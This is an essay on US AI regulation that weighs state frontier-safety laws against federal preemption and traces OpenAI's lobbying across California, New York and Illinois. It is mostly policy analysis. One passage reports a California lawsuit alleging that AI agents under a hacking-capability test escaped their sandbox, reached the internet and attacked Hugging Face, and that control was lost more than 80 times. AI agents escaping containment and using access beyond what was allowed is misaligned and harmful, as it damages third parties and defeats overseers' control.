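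The Colorado case still shows how duties can disappear without any action by Congress. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that the court paused enforcement of the law and that state lawmakers took up a replacement, which would drop the law's mandatory bias audits and disclosures and take effect only in January 2027. No federal rule on discrimination by AI replaced the requirements Colorado was giving up.

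### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, Kratsios and Sacks delivered the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered. The four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence made 27 recommendations in seven areas, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The White House asked Congress to rely on existing agencies for oversight and to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the White House wanted to override state laws on AI development, among others, and frontier safety laws would be the most obvious examples.

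Unlike the moratorium, the framework would have added some duties. It asked Congress for privacy protections and age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) lists the framework's priorities as child safety, protection of communities, free speech, innovation, training for workers and preemption. Frontier safety is not among them, and the White House warned Congress against "open-ended liability" for developers. If Congress had enacted the framework as written, companies would have had more duties to protect children but probably fewer duties concerning catastrophic risk.

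The recommendations were not binding. Two days earlier, Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, had published a draft bill called the Trump America AI Act. According to Alston & Bird, it mostly followed the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn had opposed banning state laws without federal rules to replace them, but she was evidently open to a national law.

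As of May 4, 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law or preempted state ones. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed pending bills that would restrict AI developers and the companies that use their systems. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that the White House and Congress were still negotiating over preemption in June, with no public bill text.

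Between the veto and May 2026, Trump canceled the one set of binding federal rules for frontier developers, and the federal proposals that received the most attention would have removed duties imposed by state law. Kwon could not have predicted most of this, and it would be unfair to read his letter as if he had the moratorium in mind. But he could have predicted that Congress would pass no strict safety law in that time, and his argument to Wiener depended on federal action.

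### What applied to developers in the meantime

Wiener said after the veto that the companies faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers. That was close to true for rules written specifically for frontier models, especially between January 2025, when Trump repealed Biden's order, and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let federal testers examine their models, but those agreements were voluntary. In February 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a new coding model, and OpenAI denied the accusation.

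Developers were also subject to the laws that apply to every business. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California courts on behalf of people they said ChatGPT had harmed, with claims that included wrongful death (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Later that month, a group of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, and New York's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

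Those cases mostly concerned harm to ChatGPT's users. On November 16, 2026, California brought a case much closer to the subject of SB 1047. That July, OpenAI had been testing how well experimental models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. Hundreds of AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and lost control of them more than 80 times during testing.

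Bonta sued under two California laws, neither written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The cover of his complaint does not list SB 53.

In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If so, that supports a frontier safety statute, because a statute gives every developer the same duties in advance, while an attorney general chooses whom to sue.

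The case shows that general state law can reach conduct that no legislature had in mind, which counts against the claim that developers were free to do as they liked. A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The financial penalty is harder to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta asked for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). With two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also asked the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations.

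General law is also a poor substitute for a safety rule because it doesn't specify beforehand what tests a developer should run or when to stop, and it usually applies only after something has gone wrong. It leaves the state short of information too. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. Bonta complained that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. His allegations remain unproven, but an attorney general is in a weaker position if he has to learn about accidents through subpoenas than if companies must notify him.

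SB 53 did not fill this gap. It requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 1047 might have filled it, because the vetoed bill would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours when a model acted on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Whether the attack on Hugging Face met that condition is debatable, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question in July.

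### Is a slow Congress a reason to pass a bad state law?

Opponents of SB 1047 can accept this record and still deny that California should have enacted the bill. Slow progress in Congress doesn't justify a bad state law, which might push developers into useless paperwork or, as Newsom feared, give the public a false sense of security. Inaction by Congress also isn't always a failure, since members who introduce 150 bills and pass none may disagree about what to do, and some may think the country is better off without new rules for now.

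This is a good answer to the view that a state must pass whatever bill is in front of it. Newsom's conduct shows how a governor can act on that argument. He rejected one frontier bill, said that a California law might still be warranted, and signed a different one a year later. California went a year without such a law and then got a weaker one, but that may have been better than signing SB 1047 if it was as flawed as he thought. Anthropic could make the same argument, since it had asked for specific changes to the bill and became more favorable once Wiener made some of them.

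Kwon was in a worse position to use this argument, because his main objection would have applied equally to a perfectly drafted state bill. The argument also leaves open how long a state should wait. Congress may have good reasons to pass no law, but it has not forbidden the states to act, and a decision by Congress not to regulate AI would not bar California from doing so.

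## Do state laws delay a federal law or help bring one about?

Kwon's letter treated a state law on frontier models as competing with a federal one. Legal scholars have argued since the 1980s that state laws often prompt Congress to act by giving companies a reason to want federal rules. If that holds for AI, defeating SB 1047 reduced the chance of the federal framework OpenAI asked for, whatever the company intended.

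### How state laws create demand for federal ones

Three law scholars, Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, argued in 1985 that state laws can lead an industry to seek federal regulation. An unregulated industry has little reason to ask for rules. Once one state regulates it and others threaten stricter or inconsistent rules, the industry can no longer stay unregulated. A single federal rule that overrides the states now looks better than what is coming, so the industry's lobbyists ask Congress for one. According to DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and form of federal regulation* (2007), the three scholars thought this partly explained the first significant federal laws on air pollution, which the car and soft coal industries had wanted as protection from the states. If Congress bars the states from acting first, the industry loses its reason to ask for a federal rule.

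In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) argued that because Congress represents such a large and varied population, its members tend to avoid divisive subjects, leave them to federal agencies, and concentrate on helping their own constituents. In his account, a state legislature can force members to deal with such a subject by regulating a business, which then asks Congress to override the state.

Hills wanted judges to assume, when a federal statute is unclear, that Congress had left state law alone, because businesses bring the question to Congress more dependably than their opponents do. A company that is paying to comply with a state law has a steady reason to seek preemption, while the people who benefit from the law have a weaker and less consistent reason to fight for it. Hills also thought that opponents of preemption relied on publicity rather than on procedure inside Congress, so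 a fight over preemption would take place in public. Under a moratorium, companies would already have what they wanted, and the burden of asking Congress to act would fall on their opponents, who are worse at getting its attention.

He made this argument "quite apart from whether state law is itself efficient", so it implies that a clumsy state law might prompt Congress to act as well as a good one would, or better, since it gives companies more to complain about. That doesn't justify passing clumsy laws, because people have to live under them in the meantime.

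LeClercq (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a ban would silence the states completely. Even where federal law overrides their own laws, states can still pass bills to signal resistance, recruit other states and present Congress with a united position. They have done this with bills to change the daylight saving time that federal law requires. LeClercq sees political promise in the strategy but does not present it as a remedy for preemption. States could presumably do the same under an AI moratorium. But such bills would cost developers nothing, so they would not pressure the industry to join the states in asking for a federal law.

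DeShazo and Freeman thought that pressure from both industry and environmentalists mattered. They applied the theory to climate change, which many states were regulating while Congress did nothing. State laws pushed industry to seek a federal ceiling. Environmentalists went to Congress too, because a few states could not do enough about a worldwide problem. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". On their account, if state laws were banned, environmentalists would still ask for a federal law, perhaps more urgently, but would lose industry as an unlikely ally.

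They separated the timing of a federal law from its content. State laws could bring the two sides to Congress sooner, but what Congress then passed would depend mostly on other things, including what the main interest groups wanted and which regulatory tools suited the problem. State AI laws could therefore hasten a federal law that safety advocates consider worse than the state laws it replaced.

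### A worked example

Suppose a frontier developer would spend $10 million a year to comply with a federal ceiling, or $16 million a year to comply with several inconsistent state laws. (Both figures are invented.) Its first choice would be no rule, its second the federal rule and its last the state laws.

| Situation | Expected yearly cost if Congress adds no federal rule | Developer's view of the $10 million ceiling |
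|---|---|---|
| No state is likely to act | $0 | Opposes it |
| States have an even chance of acting | $8 million | Opposes it |
| The state laws are in force | $16 million | Supports it |
| A moratorium has suspended the state laws | $0 | Opposes it |
| States have passed light laws that match | $6 million | Opposes it |

The developer changes sides when it thinks the chance of state action is above 62.5 percent, since 62.5 percent of $16 million is $10 million. Its opinion of regulation stays the same while the alternative to the federal rule changes, so a company could move from opposing a federal bill to supporting it and back again without being insincere.

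While the state laws are in force, the developer would accept a federal ceiling that cost it up to $16 million, which gives supporters of strict federal rules something to bargain with. Under the moratorium, it would not accept a ceiling that cost it anything. It would not support a federal floor in any of these situations, because a floor would not relieve it of any state duties.

The example also shows a limit of the theory. Even with the state laws in force, the developer's favorite outcome is a moratorium, which saves it $16 million, while the ceiling saves it only $6 million. State laws therefore make companies want preemption, but companies accept federal duties only if Congress demands them in exchange. In 2025, House Republican leaders offered preemption and asked for no safety duties in return.

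A ten-year moratorium on state laws removes nearly all the pressure for a federal law. A one-year moratorium might preserve some of it, because developers would know that the state laws would soon return.

Real companies may have motives that the example leaves out. A developer might want a rule that binds its more careless competitors, or its executives might be frightened of what they are building. Such a company could support the federal ceiling in every row of the table, including the fourth. Anthropic, which opposed the ten-year moratorium and asked for a national law on transparency, behaved more like such a company than like the developer in the example.

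### Car emissions

The history of car exhaust regulation in the 1960s fits the theory fairly well. Harold Kennedy and Martin Weekes, two lawyers for Los Angeles County, described it soon afterwards in *Control of Automobile Emissions*. Kennedy had asked Congress in 1954 to make manufacturers put exhaust controls on every new car. Opponents answered that a rancher in remote Wyoming or Montana had little need for expensive equipment. Kennedy's side replied that the rancher's car might one day belong to a factory worker in Los Angeles.

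California regulated car exhaust before Congress did. In 1959 its legislature told the state's director of public health to set limits by February 1960, and a state board then began certifying devices that could meet them. Congress passed its first law requiring controls on new cars in 1965. By then, a Senate committee had found that the car industry had "a willingness to accept legislation which would establish national standards". The committee warned that varying state rules "could result in chaos" for manufacturers, dealers and drivers. It also noted that carmakers were able to build the equipment into their cars, and saw no reason why the whole country should not benefit. California may have helped in a way the theory does not mention, since carmakers were already preparing to meet its limits and could hardly argue that doing so was impossible.

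The 1965 act did not expressly override state law. Congress took up that question in 1967, after federal officials had issued national standards for 1968 models. A House committee explained that those standards had made a decision necessary. Congress then barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. A federal appeals court later wrote in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* that Congress was "apparently concerned" about manufacturers facing "multiple and inconsistent requirements". Congress thus regulated carmakers before it displaced the states, an order that the sponsors of the 2025 moratorium did not follow.

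The 1967 act let the federal government waive preemption for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, which in practice meant California. An early draft would have made California prove that it needed its own rules. After what Kennedy and Weekes called "a long and bitter battle", Congress instead put the burden of proof on those who thought the national standards were good enough for the state. The federal government granted California a waiver in July 1968, so manufacturers could then face at most two sets of standards.

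In 1970 Congress set a much stricter requirement, a 90 percent cut in two of the main pollutants by 1975, though it and federal regulators later postponed the deadlines. The industry "went along because of fears of a patchwork of state regulations", according to Legal Planet's *The Car Industry's Rollback Effort* (2017). This explanation is less convincing for 1970 than for 1965, because in 1967 Congress had barred every state except California from setting standards. The 1970 act left that arrangement substantively unaltered, as the court in the Ford case noted. Carmakers may still have worried that Congress would lift the ban.

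The carmakers still disliked regulation. They had opposed any program that might raise costs and reduce sales, and had urged more research instead, according to a reference article by EBSCO. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major manufacturers for conspiring since the 1950s to prevent or delay pollution controls. They settled that September, and in 1972 the industry was asking to postpone the new standards, according to Legal Planet. This is compatible with the theory, which assumes only that companies dislike federal rules less than state ones. But it also means that the industry's "willingness" may explain the federal law less than the public's anger about smog does, or the work of Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the bill. The Johnson administration initially called Muskie's bill premature, but changed its mind when he gave federal officials more flexibility over standards and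 deadlines.

In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) departs from the usual account of the federal pollution laws of the 1970s. He argues that states with heavy industry were already cleaning up, and that their companies and workers supported federal minimum standards because these would also burden competitors in less developed states. His argument is mainly about factories and power plants, so it does not replace the usual account of the laws on car pollution. It suggests that even strong support from one industry is not enough to pass a federal law unless enough states also expect to gain from it.

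That condition may be hard to meet for AI. A polluting factory could escape a strict state's rules by moving, and federal standards removed the advantage of doing so. A developer cannot escape California's frontier law by moving, so California has less to gain from a federal law that extends its rules to Texas than an industrial state had in 1970.

### Data privacy

Privacy law began in much the same way but ended differently. As the theory predicts, companies that had done well without a federal law began to ask for one after California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018. In September 2019, 51 chief executives, including those of Amazon and IBM, signed a letter from the lobbying group Business Roundtable urging Congress to pass a national privacy law. They complained that the rules were becoming fragmented.

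Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by the spring of 2026, nearly eight years after California passed its own. Industry lobbyists instead worked to get near-identical laws through state legislatures around the country, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). Privacy advocates widely regarded these laws as gifts to the technology industry, particularly because they did not let people sue over violations.

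The last row of the table describes this outcome. Companies objected to the state laws because they were strict and because they differed, but they could deal with both problems without Congress. Once many states had passed light, matching laws, companies had less to gain from a federal law and nothing to gain from a strict one. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian had described an industry that could escape a patchwork of state laws only through a federal law, but the privacy lobbyists found this other way. Chris Lehane told Politico that he had modeled OpenAI's state campaign, which he calls "reverse federalism", on their success.

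The privacy laws gave people in many states some protection where they would otherwise have had none. Wiener cited these laws against Kwon, and they support his claim that states can act when Congress fails to. They give little support to the hope that state action will lead to a strong federal law.

### When a state law gets in the way

Kwon could have argued that state laws make a federal bargain harder. Before any state acts, supporters of regulation might settle for a modest federal law because the alternative is no law. Once a state has passed a law, the legislators who wrote it and the groups that campaigned for it may reject any federal bill that would override it with weaker rules, while the industry rejects any federal bill that lets states set stricter ones.

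State law was one obstacle to the most promising federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have replaced most state privacy laws, including California's. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their own law, and she never brought it to a vote. Another obstacle was that Senator Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement was too weak. Pelosi had defended an existing California law, but two years later she urged Newsom to veto a new California bill, SB 1047.

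Climate bills ran into the same difficulty. Representatives John Dingell and Rick Boucher argued that preemption was politically necessary to pass climate legislation, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*. The center, which defends state regulation, replied that people almost always raise the patchwork argument against state rules tougher than federal law, and concluded that the real aim was to weaken regulation. That conclusion is hasty, because a company that must already meet a federal minimum has no reason to complain about weaker state rules. Still, it is fair to consider who complains and when, because raising the federal standard to match the strictest state would provide just as much uniformity.

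Climate policy is also evidence against the theory. In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman wrote that federal legislation was "likely to soon contain a cap-and-trade regime", meaning a limit on total emissions with permits that companies could trade. Although state laws had brought industry to Congress, it had still not passed a climate law seven years later. Johnston, writing then, blamed the costs, which would have made most states losers in the short and medium term, rather than the states that had already legislated.

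The history of car regulation shows how Congress can get past an entrenched state law. In 1967 California refused to give up its standards, so Congress preempted the other states' standards and exempted California. California's refusal made the bargain slower and more bitter but didn't prevent it. Congress could do the same for AI by setting a national standard and exempting the states that had already passed frontier laws. Developers would gain little, though, because those are the only state frontier laws they have to obey.

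### How far the comparison with AI goes

A state law on cars came before a federal one and helped cause it, and Congress preserved the pioneering state's law when it acted. On privacy, companies have asked for a federal law for years without getting one. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how likely either is for AI. Scholars chose to study cars partly because a federal law followed, and a fair estimate would also have to include all the industries that states regulated while Congress ignored them.

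The histories of exhaust and privacy regulation also don't test the prediction that matters most for the moratorium, that companies would lose interest in a federal law once states were barred from regulating. Congress did not bar the states from regulating exhaust or privacy before it had rules of its own, so these cases can't show what an industry does after such a ban. The prediction rests only on an argument about companies' incentives, though those incentives seem clear enough.

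The current patchwork of state laws also costs AI developers less than a patchwork of emission limits costs carmakers. A carmaker facing two limits may have to build two versions of a car or build every car to the stricter limit. One set of practices can satisfy all three state frontier laws, so those laws are closer to the light, matching laws in the table than to the $16 million patchwork. They give developers only a modest reason to want Congress to step in. That reason would become stronger if states kept adding duties, as Illinois did with its audits, or if one began to regulate how developers train their models.

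SB 1047 would have put more pressure on developers than any of the three, because its duties began before training and it could stop a release. By the theory's logic, it was the state law most likely to send developers to Congress willing to accept binding federal rules in exchange for a limit on what states could require. But they might instead have asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI laws, as several did in 2025, and Congress might have granted it.

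## What did OpenAI do when states legislated anyway?

The Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's tax bill on July 1, 2025. Six weeks later, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's second frontier AI bill, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom. Over the next thirteen months the company went from asking California to excuse it from state rules to asking the state for stricter ones. The dates matter because an endorsement can change a bill's outcome only while legislators are still deciding.

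### The letter of August 2025

In an August 11 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) urged California to align its AI rules with federal and global standards. He did not mention SB 53 by name. He asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to letting CAISI test its models, so under this proposal it could expect to count as compliant from the law's first day.

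Suppose SB 53 had passed with this proposal in it, and two developers each had a serious safety incident. One has signed the European code, so it must tell European regulators, who can fine it if it doesn't, but California gets no report and cannot sue. The other has agreed to let CAISI test its models for dangerous abilities. If that agreement doesn't cover incidents, no government gets a report, and California must still treat the company as compliant. California would also have to treat both companies as complying with SB 53's whistleblower protections, if legislators counted those among the "state requirements".

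The weakness of Lehane's proposal was that a company only had to sign a federal agreement to get relief from the state law. He set no minimum for what the agreement had to contain and did not say what would happen if a company broke it. He also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger ones could more easily bear, so the law would have applied in full only to large developers that had not signed an agreement.

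The idea behind the letter is reasonable, since governments often accept compliance with each other's rules to spare companies duplicate work, and legislators could have added the missing conditions. Lehane also noted that the European code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering. But if so, a company already meeting them in Europe would have had little extra to do in California. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would pick whichever regulator suited them. That criticism is fair for the CAISI option but less fair for the European one, which is backed by a binding law and large fines.

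The letter was still a retreat from Kwon's position. Kwon had asked California to leave frontier models alone, while Lehane assumed the state would have rules and asked for a way around them. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) still presented the choice as between national standards and a patchwork. The interviewer in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* called this "a funny thing to say to a state governor".

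Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after the letter. The law lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but only for incident reports, and Lehane had asked for a much broader option.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It is hard to tell which provisions it fought. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reported that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office, whereas the fight over SB 1047 had been loud and public.

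Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, opposed OpenAI in that lobbying. He told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047. He also said the company had weakened New York's RAISE Act, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it close to California's law.

Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful with the two governors, who worried that an overly strict law would deprive their states of some of the benefits of the AI boom. A spokesperson for Newsom said any suggestion that one company had engineered his decisions was false. Lehane, as the lobbyist, and Calvin, as his opponent, both have reasons to make OpenAI's lobbying sound effective. California did not adopt the main request in the August letter, which is a useful check on their accounts.

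By Calvin's account, OpenAI pushed New York toward California's terms. This follows from the patchwork argument, since two matching laws are easier to obey than two different ones. But the same argument would also have supported asking California to adopt New York's stricter terms. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer article reporting that the original RAISE bill also required independent audits, which legislators removed because of industry opposition. The article does not name the companies that objected.

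*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that by April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson was citing the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) listed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". The claim about SB 53 is misleading without a date, because OpenAI lobbied against the bill before it passed.

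On August 21, 2026, two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. In a LinkedIn post, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, and called for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Lehane later added that developers should have to notify victims promptly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the post "a surprising 180".

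OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, during a kind of test that SB 53 excludes from its reporting rules. The changes OpenAI requested would have closed much of that gap. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could also create a "moat" by raising costs for OpenAI's competitors, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway. The timing is a stronger reason for caution, because California's deadline for passing bills in 2026 was ten days away and legislators had almost no chance to act on the request that year.

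### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI took sides much earlier in Illinois, first supporting a bill that few others would defend. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

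The bill would have protected developers only when the harm was very large. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a standard test, and a criminal then uses its model in a cyberattack that kills 90 people and does less than $1 billion in damage. The bill's protection would not apply, so the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law. If the same attack killed 110 people, the families would have to prove that the developer was reckless, which is much harder than proving it was careless.

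Munis reported that the bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on AI liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI said it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

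Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444 on OpenAI's behalf. She warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). But the bill would have added to the patchwork, because it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than $100 million of computing power, while California and New York use the number of computing operations. It would also have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law. OpenAI was now willing to support a temporary state law on frontier models, which Kwon's letter had not considered.

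In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said the company had backed the bill as a step toward making state and national standards match and had been "silent" on the shield, which some people mistook for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept in full because the shield was the bill's central provision, and in March 2025 Lehane had proposed federal protection from some liability for companies that joined his voluntary partnership. Still, OpenAI disowned the shield while the legislature was in session, when doing so could affect the outcome.

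By May 15, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that began the year as SB 3261, which Anthropic had supported in April. SB 315, which requires yearly audits, cleared the Illinois legislature on May 27, by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is its endorsement of SB 315, a binding state law on frontier models. The company backed the bill about two weeks before the final votes, and the bill went further than the two state laws that already existed. But its audits do not begin until 2028. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check a company against its own standards, so an auditor cannot tell the company that its framework is too weak.

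Calvin admitted to Politico that OpenAI's approach in Illinois had surprised him. He would have expected the company to push for a law copied from California's and New York's, without audits. He called its earlier conduct in the states "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. His concession deserves some weight because he had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him the year before over his work on SB 53.

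### Reverse federalism

Lehane described the Illinois endorsement as part of a plan he called "reverse federalism". A few large states would pass laws that mirrored one another, and together they would "de facto create a national standard". Congress could later write that standard into federal law. Politico presented this as a backup strategy, adopted after the industry had pressed Congress for nearly a year, without success, to block state AI laws.

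Lehane said it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and get a federal law, but that California, New York and Illinois were not waiting for one. He said these Democratic states were inclined to regulate, and he thought the question was what kind of regulation they would pass, not whether they would pass any. By matching each other's laws, they could in effect create the standards that OpenAI had "originally called for at the federal level".

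That last claim is only partly true. Illinois now requires the independent audits that Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, but none of the three state laws includes the licenses or mandatory tests he wanted.

Lehane's remark about what kind of regulation was coming may have meant that OpenAI would have preferred no state rules and was making the best of a defeat. Or he may have meant that the company never objected to the duties themselves and had found a way to make them uniform without Congress. His choice of model, the industry's light state privacy laws, favors the first reading. But he told Politico that he wanted relatively strong AI rules because they could reduce the public's growing opposition to the technology. A company has a commercial reason to want less opposition, which makes his claim easier to believe.

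Another problem with the plan is that if every state has to match the others, no state can go first with something stricter. Illinois broke the pattern by adding audits, and OpenAI welcomed the change. Two months later, in an article of July 15, Lehane listed three core elements for state laws: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned that adding much more risked "policy creep". In September he wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Under this approach, OpenAI can call an addition progress or a patchwork depending on whether it likes it, and legislators have no rule for telling in advance which it will be.

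### The California bills of September 2026

OpenAI announced on September 9, 2026, that it was endorsing four California bills that had already passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. Lehane admitted, without saying which, that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past. He said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what AI models could do.

Newsom signed two of the bills the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent organizations to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone who isn't on it from carrying out audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that they would create a separate California regime and could add to fragmentation. OpenAI had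 made a similar argument in 2024 and 2025 but now took the opposite position.

SB 1119 restricts how chatbots may interact with minors. OpenAI supported it in an August 28 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), which praised its requirements for age checks, independent audits and parental controls. Newsom signed it on September 10. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that companies could face legal liability if they fail to act when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The fourth bill, AB 1864, requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Newsom signed it on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

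The table sets OpenAI's support beside the dates on which the bills became law.

| Law | When OpenAI supported it | When the governor signed it | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | By April 2026, after lobbying against it | September 29, 2025 | Frontier developers |
| New York RAISE Act | By April 2026, after lobbying to weaken it, by Calvin's account | December 2025 | Frontier developers |
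| Illinois SB 315 | By May 15, 2026, before the final votes | July 6, 2026 | Frontier developers |
| California SB 1119 | August 28, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | Chatbot companies |
| California SB 813 | September 9, 2026, after the legislature passed it | September 9, 2026 | Organizations that assess AI |
| California AB 1405 | September 9, 2026, after the legislature passed it | September 9, 2026 | AI auditors |
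| California AB 1864 | September 9, 2026, after the legislature passed it | September 30, 2026 | Makers of synthetic DNA and the equipment for it |

An endorsement can still matter after the legislature has passed a bill, because the governor can veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. OpenAI's endorsement probably made no difference to the two bills he signed the same day. Only SB 1119 puts its main duties on companies like OpenAI, and it deals with young people's use of chatbots rather than frontier safety. In 2024 Kwon had accepted state laws on particular uses of AI, so supporting that bill required no change of position. The two audit laws still matter because they prepare California to require audits of frontier developers later. In September OpenAI was also supporting independent audits in a frontier bill pending in Massachusetts.

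### Leading the Future

While OpenAI was describing the RAISE Act as a law it supported, its president was helping to fund a campaign against the law's lead sponsor. The sponsor, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, was running for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors the AI industry, had spent well over $1 million against him by May, according to Politico. On the morning of the June 23 primary, Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, was still reporting on the industry's spending. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

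Politico named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as one of the network's funders, but did not name OpenAI. Executives may spend their own money on politics, so Brockman's donations do not show that OpenAI opposed Bores or the RAISE Act. They still give legislators a reason to be wary, because a state senator negotiating with OpenAI's lobbyists over a frontier AI bill knows that the company's president helped pay for a campaign against the last person who wrote one.

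The spending may not have decided the race, which CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) described as crowded, but it could still discourage other sponsors of state AI bills. It also fits badly with a preference for federal rules. Congress would have to pass those rules, and Bores was one of the few congressional candidates who had already written a frontier AI law.

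Other developers besides OpenAI had such connections. Committees backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May, according to Politico.

### What is left of the objection to state laws

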